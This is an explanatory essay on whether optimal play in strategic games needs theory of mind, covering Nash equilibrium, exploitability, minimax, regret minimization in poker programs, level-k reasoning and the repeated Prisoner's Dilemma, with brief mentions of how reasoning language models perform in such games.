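# Does optimal play in strategic games require theory of mind, and why do reasoning models struggle with it?

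## What do optimal play, Nash equilibrium and theory of mind mean?

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other decision-makers do. Poker, auctions and price wars are all games in this sense. A player can do well by computing a strategy that no opponent can beat, or by working out how a particular opponent behaves and responding to that. The second approach seems to require theory of mind, the psychological term for the ability to predict others from the beliefs and goals one attributes to them. Game theorists and psychologists have long asked whether it does. The question now extends to artificial intelligence because *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) reported that reasoning models solve games with a clear analytical answer but adapt poorly to opponents.

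A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long chain of thought before it answers. Developers train these models largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and receives a reward for each attempt that passes an automatic check. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (Nie, Luo and colleagues, 2026) lists mathematical verifiers, code execution and formal proofs among these checks.

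### Games, strategies and equilibrium

*Games in Normal Form* (2008), the opening chapter of Kevin Leyton-Brown and Yoav Shoham's textbook *Essentials of Game Theory*, defines a game as a set of players, a set of actions available to each player, and a rule that assigns every player a payoff for each combination of actions. A payoff is a number that measures how much the player values the outcome, for whatever reason, which can include concern for other people's welfare. When chance is involved, players compare expected payoffs, which are averages weighted by the probability of each outcome.

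A player follows a pure strategy when they settle on a single action, and a mixed strategy when they choose among actions with fixed probabilities, as if by rolling a die. In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is always the other's loss. If the payoffs always add up to some other fixed number, the game is constant-sum. Game theorists treat it the same way, because subtracting a constant from everyone's payoff doesn't change anyone's choices.

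In a repeated game, the same players meet over multiple rounds and see what happened in earlier ones. Each player can base its strategy on this history and use it as evidence about the other player. A player may therefore face an adaptive opponent, which changes its choices in response to what it has seen the player do.

A best response is a strategy that earns a player the most against the other players' given strategies (several may tie). A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the others, so no player could earn more by changing only their own strategy. Nash (1951) proved in *Non-Cooperative Games* that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium if players may randomize among their actions.

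### A worked example

In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is to play each action a third of the time. The game is therefore a poor test of strategic skill, because someone who has solved it and someone who picks at random play the same way. *Rock-Paper-Scissors Play* (Zhang, Moisan and Gonzalez, 2021) avoids this problem by changing the payoffs. Rock beating scissors pays 4 points to 0, every other win pays 3 to 1, and a tie pays 2 each. The table shows one player's points, and the opponent gets the rest of the 4.

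| Player's action | Opponent plays rock | Opponent plays paper | Opponent plays scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Paper | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Scissors | 0 | 3 | 2 |

No pair of pure strategies is stable here, because every action is beaten by another. The equilibrium must therefore be mixed, and we can find it using the condition in Nash's paper that a player in equilibrium uses an action only if no other action would earn more. A player who mixes all three actions must then earn the same from each.

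Suppose the opponent plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities $r$, $p$ and $s$. The player's expected payoffs are:

- rock: $2r + p + 4s$
- paper: $3r + 2p + s$
- scissors: $3p + 2s$

Setting the expected points for rock and paper equal gives $3s = r + p$. The three probabilities add up to 1, so $r + p = 1 - s$ and $s = 1/4$. Setting the expected points for paper and scissors equal gives $3r = p + s = 1 - r$, so $r = 1/4$. That leaves $p = 1/2$, so the mix is a quarter rock, half paper and a quarter scissors. Against this mix, every action earns 2 points on average. Both players face the same table, so the same mix works for both.

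Making rock's win more valuable has made rock less common than in the ordinary game, which looks odd at first. It happens because a player's probabilities must leave the opponent no reason to prefer one move over another, so they depend on the opponent's payoffs and not the player's own. Rock is tempting when scissors is common, so scissors must become rarer. Scissors now earns nothing against rock, so rock must become rarer too, or nobody would risk scissors. Paper becomes more common as a result.

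Uniform play, a third of each, is now a mistake. Against a uniform opponent, rock earns $(2 + 1 + 4)/3 = 7/3$ points a round, paper earns 2 and scissors 5/3, so the best response is to play rock every time. Zhang and colleagues had 45 pairs of people play 100 rounds each and found that, taken together, they chose the three actions about equally often. This may be partly because the players never saw the payoff table and had to work it out from their scores. The mistake also made little difference to their scores, because two uniform players average 2 points each, the same as two equilibrium players, and uniform play puts a player at a disadvantage only when the opponent notices it.

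### Exploitability

Exploitability puts a number on that hidden cost. It is the amount a best-responding opponent could gain against a strategy, over and above what the opponent would earn in equilibrium. Write $u(x, y)$ for the player's expected payoff when the player uses strategy $x$ and the opponent uses $y$, and $v$ for what the player earns when both play equilibrium strategies (the value of the game). In a two-player constant-sum game, whatever the player loses the opponent gains, so

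$$\text{exploitability}(x) = v - \min_{y} u(x, y).$$

In the modified game, the most damaging reply to uniform play is rock, which earns the opponent an average of 7/3 points per round and leaves the uniform player with $4 - 7/3 = 5/3$. The value of the game is 2, so the exploitability of uniform play is $2 - 5/3 = 1/3$ of a point per round. Over 100 rounds, an opponent who saw the pattern at once could expect about 233 points to the uniform player's 167. The equilibrium mix averages exactly 2 points per round against rock, paper or scissors, and hence against any mixture of them, so its exploitability is zero.

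Published figures don't all use this scale. Nie and colleagues score a pair of strategies by adding up what each player could gain by switching, which comes to 2/3 for two uniform players. They then divide by twice the range of payoffs, which here gives (2/3)/8 = 1/12. Their measure still equals zero only at a Nash equilibrium.

### Two senses of "optimal"

For a person deciding alone, the optimal choice is the one with the highest expected payoff. With several players, that definition is incomplete because, as Leyton-Brown and Shoham put it, "the best strategy depends on the choices of others." There are two ways to complete it, and they lead to different choices.

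One approach is to prepare for the worst possible opponent. The player picks the strategy $x$ that maximises the worst-case payoff, $\min_y u(x, y)$. In a two-player zero-sum game, this is equivalent to playing an equilibrium strategy and to having zero exploitability. An equilibrium strategy's worst-case guarantee does not extend to games with three players or partly shared interests, where a player can follow an equilibrium strategy and still do badly because the others did not follow theirs.

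The other repair is to do best against the opponent actually faced. If that opponent's strategy is $\hat{y}$, the optimal strategy is the $x$ that maximises $u(x, \hat{y})$, which is just a best response. Here is how four strategies in the modified game fare by both standards, in points per round:

| Strategy | Against uniform play | Against constant rock | Against its worst opponent | Exploitability |
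|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium mix | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Uniform play | 2 | 5/3 | 5/3 | 1/3 |
| Constant rock | 7/3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Constant paper | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The equilibrium mix is safe, but it doesn't take full advantage of an opponent's errors. Against an opwho plays only rock, it earns 2 points a round, while paper would earn 3. Departing from equilibrium to earn more from a particular opponent's errors is called exploitation, and it usually makes the player exploitable too, because the departure is itself an error that a watchful opponent can punish. For example, always playing rock is the best response to uniform play, but it is three times as exploitable as uniform play.

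In *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?*, de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2013) point out that a purely random entry in programming contests at ordinary rock-paper-scissors got only an average score, though nothing could beat it consistently. Stronger programs scored higher by taking points from weaker ones. *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) scores players both on how they do against 43 hand-written programs from such contests and on how exploitable they are. No program tested outperformed the top two contest entries in head-to-head play while also being harder to exploit.

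Whether optimal play requires theory of mind therefore depends on what "optimal" means. A player who wants only the guaranteed payoff can work out how to get it from the payoff table, but one who wants the most from a particular opponent needs to know something about that opponent. The kind of knowledge needed still has to be specified.

### Theory of mind and opponent models

The term "theory of mind" comes from work on apes. Premack and Woodruff (1978) wrote that an individual has a theory of mind if it "imputes mental states to himself and others". These states include purposes, beliefs, knowledge and doubt. They called this a theory because mental states have to be inferred rather than observed directly, and because the inferred states can be used to predict behaviour.

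Their subject was Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee. She watched short videotapes of a person in a cage trying to get bananas that were out of reach, for example hanging from the ceiling or lying behind a box. The experimenters paused each tape and offered her two photographs, one showing the person doing something that would solve the problem. She chose that one in 21 of 24 trials. All three errors were on one problem, in which the person had to take heavy cement blocks out of a box before moving it.

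Premack and Woodruff took this to mean that Sarah saw a person who *wanted* the bananas and *knew* how to reach them. They also offered an explanation that doesn't require Sarah to attribute mental states to the person. She had often reached for things herself, so she might have recognised a familiar sequence and picked the picture that completed it. They admitted that the experiment could not distinguish between the two explanations. They thought both could be true of the same animal, with learned associations guiding its expectations in familiar situations and a theory of mind guiding them in new ones.

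That rival explanation has an exact counterpart in games. An opponent model is any forecast of what a particular opponent will do. A player can form one using theory of mind or simply by counting the opponent's past moves. de Weerd and colleagues describe a simulated "zero-order" player that cannot represent its opponent's beliefs or goals. It remembers past moves and expects similar ones in future. In one of their examples, it gives the opponent a 50% chance of playing rock, 30% of paper and 20% of scissors. With those probabilities, rock is worth 2.1 points on average in the modified game, paper 2.3 and scissors 1.3. The player therefore chooses paper, the best response to its opponent model, without attributing any thoughts to the opponent.

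### Beliefs about beliefs

A player uses theory of mind when they predict an opponent's move by reasoning about what the opponent thinks. Suppose Ana and Ben have been playing rock-paper-scissors for a while, both mostly choosing paper.

A zero-order Ana looks only at Ben's record. She expects paper and plays scissors.

A first-order Ana attributes a belief to Ben. She puts herself in his place and reasons that, because he has watched her play paper, he believes she will play it again and will play scissors to beat it. She plays rock, relying on the belief "Ben believes that I will play paper."

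A second-order Ana considers what Ben believes about her own beliefs, such as "Ben believes that I believe he will play paper." She reasons that Ben knows he has been playing paper repeatedly and thinks she expects him to play it again, so he expects her to play scissors. He will therefore switch to rock, so she should play paper.

The same history has now produced three different moves, and which one is best depends on what kind of player Ben is. Rock is right only if he is a zero-order player who goes by Ana's past moves, and paper is right only if he is a first-order player who is thinking about what she expects. If Ben is a machine that always plays paper, the Ana who attributes no beliefs to him does best. In de Weerd and colleagues' model, a first-order player does not know in advance what sort of opponent it has, and it can go back to playing like a zero-order player if the evidence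 suggests that its opponent has no beliefs.

The nesting could in principle go on forever, but Premack and Woodruff say that humans become uncomfortable at only about four steps. They give "Harry doubts that Mary knows that John thinks he will win" as an example of such nesting. Economists have their own way of counting the steps, called level-k theory.

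## When can a player be optimal without modelling the opponent?

In rock-paper-scissors, each of Ana's three moves was right only if Ben was one particular kind of player. In some other games, one choice is best, or at least safe, whoever the opponent is.

### Dominance

An action is dominant if it earns more than every alternative no matter what the other players do. The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. The table gives typical points for one player, and the other player faces the same table.

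| Player's action | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

Defecting earns 5 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. A player who cares only about these points should therefore defect, and doesn't need to predict the other player's move. Nor do they need to know the other player's payoffs, or whether the other player is a person or a coin flip. Both players would do better if both cooperated than if both defected, but neither can bring that about alone. This argument holds only for a single round, because when the same players meet again, a move now can change what the other does later.

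If only the opponent has a dominant action, the player can assume that the opponent will take it, and reply to that. But this relies on the opponent understanding the payoffs and wanting the higher one, which is an assumption about the opponent. If the opponent is careless, the reply can be a bad one.

### The minimax theorem

Rock-paper-scissors and poker have no dominant strategy. They do have a safe one, because they are two-player zero-sum games. John von Neumann proved the key result, the minimax theorem, in 1928. With $u(x, y)$ again standing for the player's expected payoff, and with finitely many actions on each side,

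$$\max_{x} \min_{y} u(x, y) = \min_{y} \max_{x} u(x, y) = v.$$

On the left, the player commits to a mixed strategy first and the opponent picks the most damaging reply. On the right, the opponent commits first. Going second is an advantage if nobody can randomize. In the modified rock-paper-scissors game, a player who has to announce a single action can be sure of only 1 point, while a player who hears the opponent's action first can always get at least 3. If both can randomize, each order gives 2 points. The opponent gains nothing from knowing the player's exact probabilities without knowing which action will be drawn next.

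Nash's later theorem that every finite game has an equilibrium gives a short proof. Take an equilibrium $(x^*, y^*)$. Since $y^*$ is a best response to $x^*$, and the opponent gains exactly what the player loses, no other reply pushes the player's payoff below $u(x^*, y^*)$. So $x^*$ guarantees at least $u(x^*, y^*)$, and the best guaranteed payoff on the left must be at least that much. By the same reasoning, $y^*$ limits the player to at most $u(x^*, y^*)$, so the right-hand side is at most $u(x^*, y^*)$. The left can't exceed the right, because going second is never a disadvantage, so all three are equal.

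In a two-player zero-sum game with several equilibria, the player doesn't have to guess which one the opponent has chosen. Suppose $(x_1, y_1)$ and $(x_2, y_2)$ are both equilibria. Then $x_1$ guarantees the player at least the game's value $v$, and $y_2$ holds the player to at most $v$. Together they give exactly $v$, and neither side can improve by switching, so $(x_1, y_2)$ is also an equilibrium.

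Other games lack this property. *An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Neller and Lanctot, 2013) gives the example of Monica, who wants to see a film, and Gary, who would prefer a football game. Going to the film together is worth 2 to her and 1 to him, going to the football together is worth 1 to her and 2 to him, and going separately is worth 0 to both. Both joint outings are equilibria. But if Monica follows the film equilibrium and Gary follows the football one, they go separately and both get 0.

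### Finding the strategy

For a small game, the calculation is a linear program, which means maximizing a quantity subject to constraints that involve only sums and fixed multiples of the unknowns. The player looks for probabilities $r$, $p$ and $s$ that make the guaranteed payoff $v$ as large as possible. In the modified game, the constraints are:

- against rock: $2r + 3p \geq v$
- against paper: $r + 2p + 3s \geq v$
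- against scissors: $4r + p + 2s \geq v$

The probabilities must also be non-negative and add up to 1. The solution is the familiar set of probabilities, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, with $v = 2$. The linear program uses only the player's own payoff table. Nie and colleagues used linear programming to compute the correct answers for their randomly generated games.

Poker is harder because a strategy has to cover every situation that could arise. Each such situation is called an information set, and it groups all the states of the game that the player cannot tell apart, for example because they differ only in the opponent's hidden cards. Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017), in *Heads-Up Limit Hold’em Poker Is Solved*, give the example of Leduc hold'em, a toy game with six cards and 288 information sets. It has more than $10^{86}$ strategies that don't randomize, far too many to list in a payoff table.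 The sequence form, a more compact way of writing strategies, avoids this list. In 2005, researchers used it to solve a simplified poker game with almost 4 million information sets. Two-player limit Texas hold'em, which people actually play, has about $3 \times 10^{14}$ information sets.

The methods that reached games of that size rely on regret. A player's regret for an action is what that action would have earned minus what the player earned. Neller and Lanctot work through an example in ordinary rock-paper-scissors, where a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. A player picks rock and loses to paper. Paper would have tied, so its regret is 1, and scissors would have won, so its regret is 2. Under a rule called regret matching, the player chooses each action next time with probability proportional to its total positive regret, so paper gets 1/3 and scissors 2/3. If the player then picks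 scissors and loses to rock, the regret for rock rises by 1 and the regret for paper by 2. The totals for rock, paper and scissors are now 1, 3 and 2, so their next probabilities are 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3.

A person shouldn't play this way against a live opponent. Neller and Lanctot point out that an opponent who knows the rule can do the same calculations and exploit each bias as it appears. The rule is useful in self-play, where a program plays against a copy of itself and both sides use it. The two sides' mixes vary widely from round to round, but their averages over all rounds approach an equilibrium.

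*A Unified View of Large-scale Zero-sum Equilibrium Computation* (2014) gives the reason in two inequalities. Let $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ be the two sides' average strategies and $\bar{u}$ the player's average payoff. Suppose that neither side could have earned more than $\varepsilon$ extra per round by sticking to the best single strategy in hindsight. Then

$$\max_x u(x, \bar{y}) - \bar{u} \leq \varepsilon \quad \text{and} \quad \bar{u} - \min_y u(\bar{x}, y) \leq \varepsilon.$$

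Adding them gives $\max_x u(x, \bar{y}) - \min_y u(\bar{x}, y) \leq 2\varepsilon$. The payoff $u(\bar{x}, \bar{y})$ lies between those two terms, so neither side can gain more than $2\varepsilon$ by switching from its average strategy. Regret matching drives $\varepsilon$ towards zero. With $N$ actions and payoffs that differ by at most $L$, average regret after $T$ rounds is at most $L\sqrt{N/T}$. For ordinary rock-paper-scissors, this bound is about 0.035 after 10,000 rounds.

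Counterfactual regret minimization, or CFR, extends this to games with many decisions. Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*, introduced it in 2007. They proved that a player's overall regret is never more than the sum of separate regrets at each information set, so a program can reduce each of them independently. It works like this:

1. Two copies of the program start by playing at random.
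2. At each information set, the program works out how much more each action would have earned than its current mix. It weights the answer by how likely chance and the other copy were to lead there, assuming that the player was trying to get there.
3. It adds the result to a running total for that action.
4. It resets its strategy at that information set by regret matching on the totals.
5. After many repetitions, it returns the average strategy.

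The program only has to store the running totals and strategies, not a list of every complete strategy. The bound on average regret still shrinks as $1/\sqrt{T}$, but it is also proportional to the number of information sets, so big games can take a lot of computing.

### Three poker programs

Bowling and colleagues' program Cepheus plays two-player limit hold'em, in which the rules fix the size of each bet. It uses a variant called CFR+, which resets any negative running total to zero so that the program can quickly return to an action that did badly early on. The computation took 68.5 days on a cluster of 200 machines. The final strategy has an exploitability of 0.986 thousandths of a big blind (a forced bet that sets the stakes) per hand. Bowling and colleagues estimate that a perfect adversary who played 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years would still have about a 1 in 20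 chance of finishing behind.

They used the strategy from the last round of self-play instead of the average strategy, because the last one turned out to be less exploitable. The theory of the time didn't explain this. *Scale-Invariant Regret Matching and Online Learning with Optimal Convergence* (2025) has since proved that, for some newer variants of CFR and under certain conditions on the game, the best strategy from any single round also approaches equilibrium.

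Cepheus did not model any individual opponent, and its strategy was complete before the public could play against it online. Visitors lost an average of 170 big blinds per thousand hands. Many were probably weak players, and most never finished a 100-hand match. But even the top fifth of those who had played at least 500 hands lost 87 big blinds per thousand hands, measured on hands that Bowling and colleagues had not used to rank them.

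No-limit hold'em lets players choose their bet sizes, so the two-player game has about $10^{161}$ decision points. Brown and Sandholm (2017) describe Libratus, which first solved a simplified version of the game and then computed more detailed strategies for the later betting rounds as it reached them. In January 2017 it beat four top professionals over 120,000 hands, winning an average of 0.147 big blinds per hand.

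Each day Libratus recorded which opening-round bet sizes its four professional opponents, taken together, used most, to find gaps in its own strategy. Overnight it computed equilibrium replies to some of the sizes missing from its simplified game. These replies were meant to hold against any opponent, and Brown and Sandholm write that "to a first approximation" the program did not exploit its opponents. The exception they mention is that some of the overnight calculations assumed an opponent would use only the new bet size. They call this approach riskier and even exploitative, and Libratus used the results only against an opponent who chose that size most of the time.

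Pluribus plays six-player no-limit hold'em. Brown and Sandholm (2019) computed its basic strategy by self-play in eight days on a single 64-core server, then tested it against professionals who had each won more than $1 million at poker. Playing against five professionals, Pluribus won 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand over 10,000 hands. When five copies played one professional, the copies won an average of 32 thousandths per hand over another 10,000 hands. Because luck plays a large part in poker, the standard errors were large, at 25 and 15 thousandths, so these results are good evidence that Pluribus was ahead but give only a rough estimate of its margin.

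Pluribus played a fixed strategy that did not adapt to its opponents, even though the professionals could follow each other's habits, and the program's, from day to day. When it looked ahead, it allowed for other players changing course by assuming that each player could continue with Pluribus's own basic strategy or a version of it tilted towards folding, calling or raising. These four options were generic, not estimates of what any particular professional would do.

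Pluribus had no guarantee like the one behind Cepheus. With more than two players, CFR may not reach an equilibrium at all, and an equilibrium strategy may not be safe. Brown and Sandholm illustrate the second problem with a game in which several players each choose a spot on a ring and want to be as far from the others as possible. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, but there are infinitely many, and players who each pick one independently will probably end up unevenly spaced. The case for Pluribus therefore rests on its record, which shows that a player can beat experts without modelling them individually, but not that Pluribus played as well as possible against them.

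### Is computing an equilibrium already theory of mind?

One could object that these programs do reason about other minds, since an equilibrium depends on what the other side wants. Bowling and colleagues quote von Neumann's remark that real life, and the games in his theory, consist of asking "what is the other man going to think I mean to do".

Hidden cards make the objection stronger. A poker player's best move depends on what the opponent is likely to hold, and the opponent's bets are evidence about that. Strass (2026), in *Counterfactual Regret Minimisation*, notes that consistent beliefs of this kind depend on what players would do in other situations, including some that never arise. Pluribus even did something that looks a lot like thinking about what its opponents think. It tracked how likely it was, given its own strategy, to have reached the current position with each possible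 hand. It then chose a balanced plan for all of those hands before playing the one it held, so that its bets would not reveal its cards.

Kuhn poker, a small game with three cards, a jack, a queen and a king, shows what such beliefs contain. Two players each put in one chip and take one card, and there can be a single bet of one more chip. Suppose the player holds the queen and passes, and the opponent bets. The opponent was equally likely to have started with the jack or the king. In equilibrium, the opponent always bets here with the king and bluffs with the jack a third of the time. The king is therefore three times as likely as the jack, so the player believes with probability 3/4 that the opponent has it. Calling the bet wins 2 chips against the jack and loses 2 against the king, an average loss of 1 chip. Folding also loses 1 chip, so the two choices are equally good.

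Against an opponent who never bluffs, the player should always fold. Against one who always bluffs with the jack, the two cards are equally likely, so the player should always call and will break even on average. A player following the equilibrium keeps the figure of 3/4 and calls with the same frequency against both, because the figure comes from the equilibrium strategy and not from either opponent's behaviour. It is a belief about cards and involves no inference about the particular opponent's beliefs or habits.

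The player also doesn't need to model the opponent's incentives. In a zero-sum game, the opponent's payoffs are the player's own with the sign reversed. Taking the minimum over $y$ resembles perspective-taking, but it covers every possible opponent, including one with no goals, and uses no one's actual perspective. Theory of mind is a way of predicting a particular individual, and an equilibrium strategy doesn't depend on such a prediction. It would stay the same if a random number generator replaced the opponent.

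This reply is weaker outside zero-sum games. Monica and Gary's game also has a mixed equilibrium, and Monica's probabilities in it depend on how much Gary likes football, which she can't work out from her own payoffs. If nobody tells her, she has to infer what he wants, which is part of theory of mind.

### What players must know for their beliefs to be in equilibrium

Other researchers assume that players do form beliefs about each other, and study when those beliefs amount to an equilibrium. In *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, Aumann and Brandenburger (1995) use "conjecture" for the probabilities a player assigns to the others' actions. In their account, each player picks a definite action and doesn't have to randomize. A mixed strategy describes the other players' uncertainty about that action.

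Aumann and Brandenburger prove that in a game between two players, Rowena and Colin, the players' conjectures about each other's actions form a Nash equilibrium if both players know the payoffs, know that both are rational (each maximizes their expected payoff given their beliefs), and know each other's conjectures. Suppose Colin thinks that Rowena might take a certain action. He knows that she is rational, and he knows her payoffs and her conjecture about him, so that action must be a best response to her conjecture. The same reasoning applies to Rowena's conjecture about Colin, and two conjectures that contain only best responses to each other are a Nash equilibrium.

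This requires mutual knowledge, meaning that both players know the facts. It doesn't require common knowledge, in which they also know that they both know, and so on without end. Many economists, including Aumann and Brandenburger in earlier work, had thought that common knowledge was the basis of equilibrium.

With three or more players, the conditions are stricter. The conjectures must be common knowledge, and the players must have a common prior, meaning that their beliefs differ only because their information differs. One reason is that two players may disagree about a third, but even when they agree, their beliefs may not form an equilibrium. In one of the paper's examples, Rowena and Colin each choose heads or tails. A third player, Matt, can take a safe 2 points or bet that their choices match, which earns him 3 points if they do and nothing if they don't. All three agree that Rowena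 and Colin are each equally likely to choose heads or tails. If those choices were independent, they would match half the time and the bet would be worth 1.5 points. But Matt has information that leads him to expect a match with probability 3/4, so he values the bet at 2.25 points and takes it. The beliefs about individual players therefore do not form an equilibrium, even though every player is rational and knows the others' conjectures.

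Knowing another player's conjecture is a strong requirement, though Aumann and Brandenburger suggest it can be met, for example when a car buyer knows which bargaining statistics the salesman has seen. Their conditions are sufficient but not necessary for equilibrium, and they say themselves that players can "blunder" into one without knowing much about anything. Cepheus calculated a strategy close to equilibrium. So players can reach an equilibrium through detailed knowledge of each other's minds, but in two-player zero-sum games a player doesn't need that knowledge.

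### What the guarantee costs

In rock-paper-scissors, a player who uses the equilibrium mix breaks even on average, even against a weak opponent. In poker, an equilibrium player can profit, because some mistakes, such as folding a very strong hand, lose chips even to an opponent who isn't looking for them. Cepheus beat the visitors who played against it this way. But a player who waits for such mistakes can miss most of the available winnings.

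Bowling and colleagues compared Cepheus with best responses to older poker programs. A best response to Hyperborean 2009, a competition entry, would win 441 thousandths of a big blind per hand. Cepheus won about 19, roughly 4% as much. Against Polaris 2008, which had narrowly beaten human professionals, a best response would win 235 and Cepheus won 22. To win the rest, a player has to find the particular opponent's weaknesses. Brown and Sandholm wrote in 2019 that existing methods for doing this needed too many hands to compete with human ability outside small games.

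## When does the best move depend on who the opponent is?

Cepheus didn't need information about its opponents because an equilibrium strategy is safe against anyone in a two-player zero-sum game. In other games, a player who has computed an equilibrium may still need to know who else is playing before choosing a move.

### Guessing what others will guess

Suppose everyone in a group picks a number from 0 to 100, and the prize goes to whoever is closest to two thirds of the average. The average can't exceed 100, so the target can't exceed 66.7, and it makes no sense to guess higher. If everyone realizes this, the target can't exceed 44.4. Repeating the same reasoning lowers the limit to 29.6, and so on. The only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to pick 0.

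In *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, Nagel (1995) ran this game with 67 students in four groups. Their first guesses averaged 36.73, and nobody chose 0, the equilibrium. Two thirds of that average is about 24.5, which was roughly the winning guess, so a player who chose the equilibrium would have lost.

Level-k theory describes how people arrive at such guesses. A level-0 player picks at random, which gives 50 on average. A player at each higher level best-responds to the level below, so a level-1 player guesses two thirds of 50, or 33.3. A level-2 player guesses 22.2, a level-3 player guesses 14.8, and a level-$k$ player guesses $50 \times (2/3)^k$. Nagel's students clustered around levels 1 and 2, and no more than a tenth of them went beyond level 2.

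The guess closest to 24.5 is that of level 2. Level 1 is about 9 too high and level 3 about 10 too low, so a student who reasoned one step further than level 2 would have done worse. What pays is to be one step ahead of the others, which requires knowing roughly where they stop. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, list average guesses for many groups, and the best level differs between them:

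| Group | Average guess | Two thirds of it | Closest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executives | 37.9 | 25.3 | 2 |
| US high school students | 32.5 | 21.7 | 2 |
| Portfolio managers | 24.3 | 16.2 | 3 |
| Game theorists | 19.1 | 12.7 | 3 |

The most common guess among the game theorists was 0, which was too low even in that company.

Level-k theory has an odd consequence for deep thinkers. A level-5 player believes that everyone else is at level 4, although such people are rare. In Camerer and colleagues' cognitive hierarchy model, a player who thinks $k$ steps ahead expects a mixture of all the lower steps, in their true proportions. The share of players at each step follows a Poisson distribution,

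$$f(k) = \frac{e^{-\tau}\tau^k}{k!},$$

where $\tau$ is the average number of steps. Values between 1 and 2 explained the results of nearly 100 games, and Camerer and colleagues suggest 1.5 for new ones.

With $\tau = 1.5$, a step-2 player expects 40% of the others to be at step 0 and 60% at step 1. The expected average is then $0.4 \times 50 + 0.6 \times 33.3 = 40$, so the player guesses 26.7. A step-3 player guesses 23.9, a step-4 player guesses 22.8, and the guesses level off at about 22. Extra steps do no harm here, but they soon stop helping, because a player who reasons many steps in this model knows that most others don't.

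Depth of reasoning is therefore a doubtful measure of skill. Kader and Lee (2025), in *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models*, gave the game to six language models. Two reasoning models, OpenAI's o1-preview and Claude Sonnet 4 in its thinking mode, reasoned more steps ahead than samples of people. This helps in a group of similar models, but a guess from level 3 or beyond would have been too low to win against Nagel's students.

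A forecast of how people think can increase a player's earnings even without any information about the individual opponents. For each of five sets of experimental games, Camerer and colleagues calculated how much more a subject would have earned by best-responding to the cognitive hierarchy forecast, with $\tau$ estimated from the other four sets. The gain was between 17% and 71% of what the subject would have gained from perfect knowledge of the other subjects' choices. Best-responding to the Nash prediction would have produced between −4% and 39% of that perfect-knowledge gain. The negative figure came from games with mixed equilibria, where best-responding to the Nash prediction would have earned slightly less than the subjects actually did.

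People sometimes play close to equilibrium on their first attempt. Camerer and colleagues also discuss games in which players decide whether to enter a market with limited room, and roughly the right number enter the first time. People also learn from earlier rounds. Nagel announced the results after each round, and by the fourth, the median guesses in her four groups had fallen to between 3 and 10. A guess of 24 would by then have been far too high, so a good forecast of first guesses would soon have been out of date.

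The guessing game has a fixed prize, and equilibrium play fails there because there are more than two players. With only two, it can fail if their interests partly overlap. In *CHBench*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2025) describe a game with two actions, A and B. If both players choose A, each loses 8 points. If both choose B, each gets 1. If they choose differently, the one who chose A gets 5 and the other gets 0. In the mixed equilibrium, each player chooses A a third of the time and earns 2/3 of a point per round on average. Against an opponent who picks at random, the same strategy loses an average of 1/6 of a point per round, while always choosing B earns 1/2. The random player then earns 3, because the other player never chooses A. Liu and colleagues conclude that earnings alone are a poor guide to how well someone reasons.

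### Playing the Prisoner's Dilemma more than once

Defecting is dominant in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, but not when the same players meet again. In one version from Dal Bó's *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, two cooperators get 65 points each and two defectors get 35 each. If only one player defects, the defector gets 100 and the cooperator gets 10.

Suppose the game lasts four rounds and both players know it. One possible opponent plays tit-for-tat, which means cooperating in the first round and then copying the other player's previous move. The table shows a player's total payoff against this opponent and two simpler ones.

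| Player's strategy | Opponent always defects | Opponent plays tit-for-tat | Opponent always cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 140 | 205 | 400 |
| Cooperate three times, then defect | 65 | 295 | 295 |
| Always cooperate | 40 | 260 | 260 |

In the only Nash equilibrium, both players defect in every round. *A Continuous Dilemma* (Friedman and Oprea, 2012) traces this observation to Nash. Both players defect in the fourth and last round because no later round can be affected. That makes the third round effectively the last, and the same reasoning applies back to the first. But a player who always defects against tit-for-tat gives up 90 points.

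A player who doesn't know which opponent they have can find out by cooperating until the opponent defects, defecting from then on, and defecting in the last round regardless. Compared with always defecting, this strategy gains 90 points against tit-for-tat (scoring 295) and loses 25 against constant defection (scoring 115). If these are the only two possible opponents, it is the better choice whenever the chance of tit-for-tat is above 25/115, or about 22%. Cooperative opponents are common enough for this to matter. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017) reviewed earlier experiments with a known last round and ran a new one. They found that the details of the game strongly affect how much people cooperate at the start, although the backward argument leads to constant defection in every case.

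When nobody knows which round will be the last, cooperation can be an equilibrium too. Suppose that after every round there is a probability $\delta$ of another one, and that the opponent plays the grim strategy: cooperate until the other player defects, then defect forever. Cooperating throughout earns an expected $65/(1-\delta)$. Defecting from the start earns 100 once and 35 in every later round, which comes to $100 + 35\delta/(1-\delta)$. Cooperation is at least as good if

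$$65 \geq 100(1-\delta) + 35\delta, \quad \text{or} \quad \delta \geq \frac{35}{65} \approx 0.54.$$

With $\delta = 0.75$, cooperating earns 260 and defecting earns 205, so two grim players are in equilibrium. Two players who always defect are also in equilibrium, because neither can gain by cooperating alone. A player can't tell from the payoffs and $\delta$ alone which equilibrium they are in.

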